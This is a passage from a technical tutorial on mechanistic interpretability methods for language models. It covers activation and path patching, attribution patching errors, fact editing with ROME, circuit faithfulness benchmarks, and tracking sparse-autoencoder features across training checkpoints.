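| Probability of "are" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 50% |
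| Log-probability of "are" | −0.51 | −2.30 | −1.05 | 70% |
| Logit difference, "are" minus "is" | 0.41 | −2.20 | −0.62 | 61% |

Probabilities are a strongly nonlinear function of the logits, so the same contribution can look decisive or trivial depending on the starting probability. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference, the probability of "are" might rise from 1% to 7%, from 30% to 76%, or from 95% to 99%. The logit difference rises by 2 in all three cases. It is also a nearly linear function of the residual stream, which suits a model whose components add their outputs to that stream.

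Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two such heads for the name task, the negative name movers. After the swap, "Mary" had a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected.

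The next table shows how many heads of three kinds they detected with each combination of corruption and score.

| Corruption | Score | Name movers (of 3) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |

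With the logit difference, the two corruptions agree on these counts, though they still disagreed about other heads in the circuit.

The score also affected the map for factual recall. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens using probability, but 1.22 times using the logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 using probability and 0.77 using the logit difference, so the last token had the smaller effect under the logit difference. The early site that Meng and colleagues reported therefore stands out as sharply as it does partly because they measured probability after adding noise.

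Log-probability avoids some of these problems, but it stops rising once the model is nearly certain. It also rises when a component promotes "are" and "is" together, which is not evidence that the component handles agreement. The logit difference can mislead too, because the model strongly favours "is" in the corrupted run, and a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit for "is" and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but advise checking the two words separately. Computing several metrics takes almost no extra work once the runs are done.

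### Restoring a clean state or inserting a corrupted one

A researcher can also insert a corrupted state into the clean run and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This tests whether the clean state is necessary for the answer, while restoring that state in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between restoring clean values and inserting corrupted ones with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head's output does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, so a trace finds only the neuron. Inserting corrupted values finds both the head and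 the neuron, because breaking either one breaks the answer.

Restoring has the advantage when either of two parts is enough. If two heads each carried the subject's number to position 4, and one was enough, restoring either head would bring back "are". Corrupting only one of them would change nothing, because the other would still carry the number.

For a symmetric pair such as "keys" and "key", the two experiments are the same operation with the prompts exchanged. Inserting a state from the "key" run into the "keys" run is also a restoration if "The key to the cabinet" is treated as the clean prompt. Running the trace in both directions therefore covers both tests. It can also reveal an asymmetry in the circuit. For example, if the model predicts "are" only when two components both signal a plural, a singular signal from either one is enough for "is".

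### One layer or several

Restoring several layers together makes weak effects visible, but the result measures the combined effect of all the layers in the window. For example, Meng and colleagues got their MLP peak at layer 17 by restoring layers 13 to 22.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together is just the sum of small effects from each layer. They restored each layer separately and summed the effects over the same window. When they added noise and measured probability, as in the original experiment, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

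The excess could arise because the layers compute something together, or because a wide window blocks corrupted information that would otherwise enter between restored layers. The comparison does not distinguish these explanations. The recommended approach is to start with single layers and use windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

### From whole states to single latents

Restoring the whole residual stream at one layer and position shows where information is, but not which part of the model put it there. Restoring the output of one attention head isolates that head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units and moving to smaller ones where the effects are large.

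The smallest interventions change only part of a vector. Let $h$ be the clean state and $h^*$ the corrupted one. To restore only a direction $u$ of length 1, or only latent $i$ of an SAE, the researcher replaces $h^*$ with

$$h^* + \big((h - h^*) \cdot u\big)\,u \qquad \text{or} \qquad h^* + (z_i - z_i^*)\,d_i$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i^*$ are the latent's values in the two runs. The second formula is the steering edit, applied at one position with the strength set to the clean value. If the plural latent has a value of 2 after "keys" and 0 after "key", the patch adds $2d_i$. Comparing the recovery with that of the whole state shows how much of the effect the latent accounts for. If restoring the state recovers 80% and restoring the latent recovers 20%, most of the number signal at that place must lie outside this latent.

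### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so a large effect does not show which route the effect took. For example, head L13 H7 in Pythia-1B could raise the score of "are" directly or through the verb neurons in layers 14 and 15. Path patching separates the two by letting a change travel from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver) while blocking other routes.

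*Interpretability in the Wild* uses the following procedure, which inserts corrupted values into a clean run:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean value. MLP blocks recompute normally. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with that value, and let the rest of the model respond.

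The drop in the logit difference measures the path's importance. A study of L13 H7's influence on the verb would use the final hidden state as the receiver. Because the MLP blocks recompute, the measured effect would include the route through the neurons in layers 14 and 15. Also holding those neurons at their clean values would remove that route, and any remaining effect would come from the head's other routes to the output.

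Meng and colleagues had already used a version of this idea to test their conclusion about MLPs. They restored a state at the last subject token but kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. This is better evidence for the role of middle-layer MLPs than the results from ten-layer windows, because it shows that the early states act through those MLPs.

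*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formalised the method so that researchers can state precisely which paths a behaviour depends on. The method is hard to apply exhaustively because models have so many paths. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 direct connections in Gemma-2-2B. Testing each one separately on many prompts usually takes too much compute.

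### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of $m$ with respect to a state gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in that state changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the clean and corrupted states gives a first-order estimate of the indirect effect:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(s) = (h - h^*) \cdot \nabla m(h^*)$$

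A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, produces this gradient for every state, so the whole estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For the neurons of Pythia-1B on the five-token prompt, those three passes replace 655,360 restored runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to connections between components and removed the least important ones. Averaged over the paper's tasks, this recovered known circuits better than existing automated methods, including ones that used exact patching.

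Attribution patching's estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activation between the corrupted and clean runs. Suppose the rest of the network computes the score $m(a) = \max(0,\ a - 1)$ from an activation $a$ that is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Restoring the clean activation raises the score from 0 to 2. But the gradient at $a = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0 and misses the component.

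Integrated gradients reduce this error by taking the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean states and averaging:

$$\text{IE}(s) = (h - h^*) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla m\big(h^* + t\,(h - h^*)\big)\, dt \;\approx\; (h - h^*) \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla m\big(h^* + t_k (h - h^*)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the number of points and each $t_k$ is a fraction of the way along the path. In the example, three evenly spaced points are $a$ = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, where the gradients are 0, 1 and 1. The average gradient is ⅔, and multiplying it by the difference of 3 gives the correct effect of 2.

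The integral equals the exact effect if only one state moves and the rest of the input stays corrupted. This requires $S$ backward passes per component, which removes much of the compute saving. Moving all components along the path together takes less compute because they share the passes, but the result is no longer exactly the effect of restoring one component alone.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how far these estimates are from exact patching. Besides the name task, they used factual recall and "greater-than", in which the model has to complete the prompt with a number larger than an earlier one. For each task, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the curvature of the score. They applied it in five small steps,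 which takes as much compute as ten-point integrated gradients.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |

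Integrated gradients improve the estimates in every case, but the improvement is large only for GPT-2. The one-component version should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M's name task, 35 points gave an error of about 18.5%, no better than ten points. Too few points therefore cannot fully explain the remaining error, and the estimated intervention may not match the exact one. For factual recall on Pythia-410M, none of the estimates is accurate enough to replace exact patching.

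Zhang and Wang report that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. Corrections that account only for the component therefore tend to fail. A single-step curvature correction usually helps and needs only one extra backward pass, but it raised the error from 22% to 47% on Pythia-410M's name task because the activation change was too large for a quadratic approximation.

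Missed components are the more serious problem when attribution patching is used as a first screen. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Exact patching of the top 20 candidates would have missed it. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two causes of such false negatives. The gradient can be misleading at the starting point, and positive and negative effects can cancel. The paper presents a modified estimate that addresses both, and it also gives a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

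Zhang and Wang suggest using the ratio of the curvature term's size to the first-order estimate as a warning. On Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off. Exactly patching both the flagged components and the highest-ranked ones would still take less than half the runs of a full sweep, and it would have included the missed GPT-2 head, whose ratio was 1.32.

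## What a causal trace does and does not show

Suppose restoring the clean state at position 1 after layer 5 recovers 80% of the preference for "are". That figure is for one model, one set of prompts, one corruption and one score. Researchers usually want to conclude more, and each stronger claim needs its own test.

| Claim about the state | What restoring it contributes | Further test |
|---|---|---|
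| It affects the verb on these prompts | Direct evidence | New prompts and a second kind of corruption |
| The model needs it | Nothing, because restoring tests sufficiency | Insert the corrupted state into the clean run, alone and together with possible substitutes |
| The model stores the information in that layer | Little, because the state may only pass on information from elsewhere | Change the layer's own weights or outputs and compare with the same change in other layers |
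| It implements the variable "number of the subject" | Evidence that it carries some difference between the prompts | Swap in states from other sentences and check every output that the variable predicts |

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their traces to decide where to edit facts. Their method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden instead of Spain. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, because traces averaged over many facts pointed to the early and middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where editing that fact will work.

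They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each one they added noise to the subject, restored MLP outputs five layers at a time, and recorded the largest recovery at each layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If the edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

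A stronger causal trace at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score, which measures edit success, was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures make the case against tracing look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. The rest of the study is more convincing. The team added three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing could have explained much more, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It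 added the most on a task that the team designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

The usual reply, which Hase and colleagues also make, is that tracing locates information as it flows through the model, while an edit changes weights. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. The running example shows why carrying information differs from storing it. Restoring the vector for "keys" before the first layer recovers 100% of the answer, although no layer has computed anything yet. Likewise, a strong effect after layer 5 could occur even if layer 5 contributed nothing.

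The result also weakens a common way of confirming a trace, which is to edit the model at the layer the trace identified and check that the behaviour changes. When edits succeed at almost every layer, success at that layer is little evidence that the trace identified the right one. Comparing the edit there with the same edit at other layers is more informative.

### When two components share the work

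A trace can also mislead about which components the model needs. Suppose two heads, A and B, each signal a plural subject in the clean run but not in the corrupted run. The score is 1 if the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and 0 if it gives "is" the higher probability. In the last column, each head adds half a point.

| Experiment on head A | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary | Effects add up |
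|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from restoring A in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Loss from corrupting A in the clean run | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Loss minus gain | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments will therefore overlook every component in one of these arrangements.

The last row is the interaction effect, the subject of Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. In the notation used for tracing, with $m_{\text{inserted}}(s)$ for the clean run that receives the corrupted state $s$,

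$$\text{INT}(s) = \big(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{inserted}}(s)\big) - \big(m_{\text{restored}}(s) - m_{\text{corr}}\big)$$

The interaction arises because a patch changes one component while the rest of the residual stream still comes from the other prompt. Later layers combine the two nonlinearly, so the effect of the patch depends on what the rest of the stream contains. For a smooth score the team proves that

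$$\text{INT}(s) = \delta_s^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_s$ is the change in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the score between the runs. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts produce similar activations or the later layers respond almost linearly.

In the running example, subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and ranking the attention heads by loss or by gain gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.996). In the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names with no repetition. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

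The heads in the name task show this disagreement. Restoring L9 H9, one of the name movers, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the 12th-largest drop. The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by the loss from corruption, but only one did by the gain from restoration, because restoring their signal helps only if later heads also have the other inputs needed to use it.

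A trace can miss components even when the interaction is small. When the corruption exchanged the two names, the rankings nearly agreed, but ranking by loss placed all four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, outside the top 26. Like any swap, this one does not reveal components that behave the same way on both prompts.

Self-repair also complicates removal, because other components change their behaviour after the researcher switches one off. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the logit difference, and after its removal a later head raises its own contribution from 0.2 to 1.5. The measured loss is then only 0.7. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for missing heads, by an amount that varied between inputs. They compare this with experiments on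 zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for self-repair in GPT-2 small by measuring each head before and after removing the name movers. After the name movers were removed, the loss from removing L10 H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup, and L11 H2 went from harming the answer to helping it. But three of the four heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* described as backups resembling name movers contributed about the same with or without the name movers. These heads may do the same kind of work as the name movers without compensating when those are removed.

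Finding such relations requires removing components in combination. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more. It takes less computation to first measure both the gain and the loss for every component, then test combinations only where the two differ.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Patching only part of a vector, such as a direction or an SAE latent, can produce the expected output by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed this for patches along a direction.

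A network with three hidden units is enough to show this. It copies a number $x$ to the output through the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, which it reads out with the weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Unit 1 varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 has a nonzero output weight, but its value is zero for every input, so it is dormant. Only unit 3 carries $x$ to the output.

Now take the state for $x = 1$ and patch in the value for $x = 5$ along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out unit 3 altogether:

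$$(1, 0, 1) + \big((4, 0, 4) \cdot v\big)\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The difference between the inputs entered through unit 1, and the patch passed it to unit 2. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In the name task, the correct answer depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. At each of two places in layer 8, they trained a direction to carry this information using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They then measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

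| Patch at the last token | Hidden units of the MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole vector slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The team found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

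They obtained a stronger version with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along trained directions in the MLP blocks changed the model's answers, while patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They also proved that every such patch has an equivalent ROME-style edit to the MLP's output matrix. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere.

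Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are ordinary facts about a network's geometry, and that the test for them also flags genuine directions. The test removes the part of a direction that the output weights ignore and checks how much of the effect remains. In the small network, the genuine direction is unit 3 alone, $(0, 0, 1)$, and removing the ignored part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

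That number depends on the vector's length. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the vector to length 1, as the original code does, would increase the loss. In fact, the same calculation with the rescaled vector gives an output of 5, and unit 3 passes the test. But the misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and without it gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's output. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions in this network, so the reply is right about the example, though for a different reason. GPT-2 small is a fairer setting for the test because each of its MLP blocks has 768 outputs. The network in the example has only one, so the remaining part of every direction points the same way.

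Wu and colleagues also point out in their reply that the MLP direction in the name task switched the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases. They often see about 85% in their own work, and they consider 4.2% a failure to find any structure. This criticism is fair for the name experiment but does not apply to the experiment on facts, where the patches did change the answers.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and Geiger is an author of both. They agree that these directions are common. A claim about mechanism depends on whether the model ever uses the route on ordinary inputs. No input to the small network activates unit 2, so a direction that works through unit 2 cannot explain how the network copies numbers. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch, and looking for evidence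 beyond the final output. Patching the whole vector as a comparison takes one extra run per prompt.

SAE latents could have a similar problem, because the encoder row that reads a latent can differ from the decoder direction that writes it. The risk should be lower than with DAS, since SAE training does not reward latents for affecting the model's output. But searching thousands of latents for those with the largest effect brings the risk back.

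### How to check a circuit

A circuit is a claim about many components together. The standard check is faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit works normally. The researcher gives every component outside the circuit the value it has on the other prompt and computes

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the score of the full model, $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component replaced. If these scores are 3, 2.4 and −3, the faithfulness is 5.4 / 6 = 90%.

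A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If either of two heads is enough to produce "are", a circuit with only one of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly. *Interpretability in the Wild* tests completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their scores. Removing the circuit's one head from both would break the circuit but not the model, which shows that the circuit is missing a component.

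Interactions can also distort these scores. In the name task, replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads shifted the output towards the correct name when the circuit was intact, but towards the wrong name when it was replaced. A single score for the circuit doesn't show this change.

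Two further controls protect against accepting a circuit that fits only the prompts used to find it. The first tests the circuit on new prompts, preferably with new words. The second compares it with random circuits of the same size, because a large enough circuit will reproduce much of the behaviour whatever it contains.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built both controls into a public benchmark for interpretability methods. The private test set for the name task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method proposes circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and its score is the average distance between their faithfulness and 1:

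$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

where $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the connections. A score of 0 is perfect. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – |
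| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The gradient-based estimates did well, and integrated gradients along the inputs was the best method overall. Exact patching did much worse on Qwen than the estimates meant to approximate it. One reason may be that the benchmark team had to use fewer prompts for exact patching. The other is that exact patching tests one connection at a time, and individual effects need not predict the effect of replacing thousands of connections together, so estimating every individual effect accurately does not guarantee a good circuit.

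The other track tests whether a method can locate a named variable. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, such as addition with a carried digit. The algorithm carries a one in 17 + 25 = 42 but not in 30 + 47 = 77. If certain features represent the carried digit, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps in which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

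These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers. A "neuron" here is any single coordinate of a hidden vector.

| Variable | Trained directions (DAS) | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, multiple choice | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
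| Carried digit | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

SAE latents were no better than neurons, and on the multiple-choice variables they were clearly worse. This is disappointing for SAEs because most of these tests used the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special meaning. The comparison was fair because the same supervised procedure selected the neurons and the latents. But like the earlier detection tests, it covers only variables the researcher has already named.

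DAS won most comparisons, but it trains its directions on the outcome that the benchmark measures. Makelov and colleagues showed that directions found this way can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant. The scores for the carried digit were at chance. Gemma-2-2B may not use such a variable, or it may represent it in a form that none of these methods can capture.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

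A circuit can pass all of these checks while a different explanation fits the same results. In 2026 two position papers argued that researchers should therefore say what they assume when they make a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow the idea from econometrics, where a paper normally explains why its data can separate cause from coincidence. They list three assumptions behind activation patching:

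- The components under test account for every route to the output. Redundancy and self-repair violate this.
- The patch does not activate a route that is normally idle, as in the three-unit network.
- The score reflects the property of interest, which even the logit difference does not always do.

They ask researchers to name such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. For example, the assumption about routes is false for the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, because L15 H2 also carries part of the signal. Researchers can still conclude that the identified components are sufficient for most of the effect, but not that they are how the model does agreement.

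Lin and Liu also audited published work. None of the ten papers they read closely had a section on such assumptions, and eight fully or partly treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as if it settled the causal question. They chose the ten papers themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers, by two independent coders, adds less than its size suggests because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether the body of a paper discusses its assumptions.

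Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, begin by asking which claims a given kind of evidence can support. A probe shows that a property can be read from a state. Ablating a circuit shows that doing so changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but ablating other circuits might have the same effect. They call a quantity identifiable if the evidence leaves only one possible answer, and by that standard ablation does not identify a unique circuit.

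Some researchers are more pragmatic and judge an interpretability method by whether it works on a measurable task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of prompts doesn't show where the method will fail, and that explicit assumptions give researchers a reason to expect that it will or won't transfer.

Hu and colleagues suggest going beyond showing that a component matters by saying what it does and deriving predictions that could fail. If L13 H7 carries the subject's number to position 4, replacing its output with the one it has after "key" should change the verb neurons in layers 14 and 15, but not predictions about locks and doors. Its output after any other singular subject, such as "dog", should have the same effect. If only the output after "key" has this effect, the head is carrying the word rather than its number.

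## Following features with one autoencoder per checkpoint

Pythia-1B learned subject–verb agreement between steps 512 and 2,000. SAEs could help show whether a latent for plural subjects appeared in that interval, but it is hard to tell which latent at one checkpoint, if any, corresponds to a given latent at another. Researchers have tried three designs.

| Design | Can detect | Must miss | Sign of failure |
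|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the final checkpoint's SAE to earlier ones | When a direction that the final model uses starts to carry a signal | Features that later disappeared or had another direction earlier | Low explained variance at early checkpoints |
| Train a fresh SAE at each checkpoint and match latents | Features from any stage, including temporary ones | Links between latents that one of the runs happened not to learn | Low overlap even between two SAEs from one checkpoint |
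| Start each SAE from the previous one | Gradual changes in a numbered latent | New features that no latent moves to cover | A latent's history changes when the chain starts elsewhere |

### Applying the final SAE to earlier checkpoints

Backward application uses only one SAE, trained on the final checkpoint, so each latent has the same index at every checkpoint. For example, the researcher feeds it activations from step 1,000 and checks whether the plural latent fires on "keys".

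If the latent doesn't fire at an earlier checkpoint, the model may still represent plurality there. Suppose the latent's encoder row is (1, 0), and the latent fires when its reading, the dot product of that row with the activation, exceeds 0.5. In the final model, a plural subject has the activation (2, 0), so the reading is 2. At an earlier checkpoint, the model represents plurals just as strongly but along (0.6, 0.8), so the reading is 1.2. Earlier still, the direction is (0.2, 0.98) and the reading is 0.4, so the latent doesn't fire. A plot of these readings would make the feature seem to appear and grow stronger, although only its direction changed. Shorter activations early in training have the same effect. Scaling all activations to one length corrects for this, but not for rotation.

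The basic check is to report explained variance at every checkpoint. In He et al.'s comparison on Pythia-160M, an SAE trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones, while SAEs trained separately for each checkpoint explained 73–82% of the variance. These SAEs decomposed the rows of the readout matrix, so the gap may be larger or smaller for SAEs trained on activations. A useful second check is to train a probe on the early checkpoint's own activations. If the probe separates plural from singular subjects but the latent does not activate, the fault lies with the SAE.

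The design is safer when the models are similar, such as a base model and its fine-tuned versions. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies a base model's SAE to several fine-tuned versions so that the set of latents stays the same. Its choice of latent is questionable because it follows the one with the highest average activation over all prompts, which may respond to something that nearly every text contains. It also measures this latent at the layer where a probe works best, which may not be the layer the SAE was trained on.

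### Fresh SAEs and the seed baseline

Training a new SAE on each checkpoint can reveal features that exist only for part of training. But *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that separately learned dictionaries cannot be compared directly. The researcher has to match their latents, and even two SAEs trained on the same activations match only in part. Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between two such SAEs for Llama 3 8B, so a 30% overlap between SAEs from different checkpoints would not be evidence that the model changed.

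A simple model shows how to correct for this. Suppose each SAE draws its $m$ latents from a pool of candidate features, and candidate $j$ turns up with probability $p_j$ at checkpoint A and $q_j$ at checkpoint B. If the runs are independent, the expected overlaps are

$$O_{AA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j p_j^2, \qquad O_{BB} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j q_j^2, \qquad O_{AB} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j p_j q_j \;\le\; \sqrt{O_{AA}\,O_{BB}}$$

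If nothing changed between the checkpoints, $p_j = q_j$ for every candidate and the three overlaps are equal. It is therefore useful to compute the ratio $O_{AB} / \sqrt{O_{AA}\,O_{BB}}$, which is 1 when nothing changed and 0 when the checkpoints have no candidates in common. With 30% overlap within each checkpoint and 12% between them, the ratio is 0.4. The ratio equals the fraction of features that persisted, here 40%, only if easily recovered features were no more likely to persist than others.

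Researchers have to measure the baseline at both checkpoints, because it can differ between them. Suppose two SAEs agree on 42% of latents at a late checkpoint but on only 10% at an early one. The expected overlap between the checkpoints is then at most √(0.42 × 0.10), or about 20%. A researcher who compared that 20% with the late baseline alone would conclude that about half the features had changed. The early baseline is likely to be low, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights.

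The comparison is invalid if all the SAEs start from the same random weights or if some are trained on less data than others. Earlier work had matched many latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that these SAEs had all started from one seed, and they think this probably contributed to the matches. The same error could affect comparisons between checkpoints, so every run needs its own seed. Ghosh and colleagues found that overlap rises with the amount of training data, so if the SAEs for early checkpoints are trained on less data to save compute, the lower overlap could be mistaken for a change in the model.

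An overlap clearly below the baseline could mean either that the features are new or that old features have new directions. Running both models on the same text and matching latents by when they fire can distinguish the two, because rotation does not affect firing in a freshly trained SAE. This kind of matching needs its own seed baseline. Using three seeds at each of 32 checkpoints would triple the earlier estimate for one layer from 384 GPU-hours to 1,152.

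### Comparing types of latents in a bilingual model

*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) avoids matching latents between checkpoints by counting how many of each type each dictionary contains. The study used a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained mainly on English and Japanese, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a separate TopK SAE on layer 12 of 24, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token. The SAEs' training text was half English and half Japanese Wikipedia.

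For each latent, they collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. A latent counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of its texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. For the first 100 latents of each SAE, they also judged by hand whether each one fired on a single token, on expressions with the same meaning, on related meanings such as "cat" and "dog", or on nothing recognisable.

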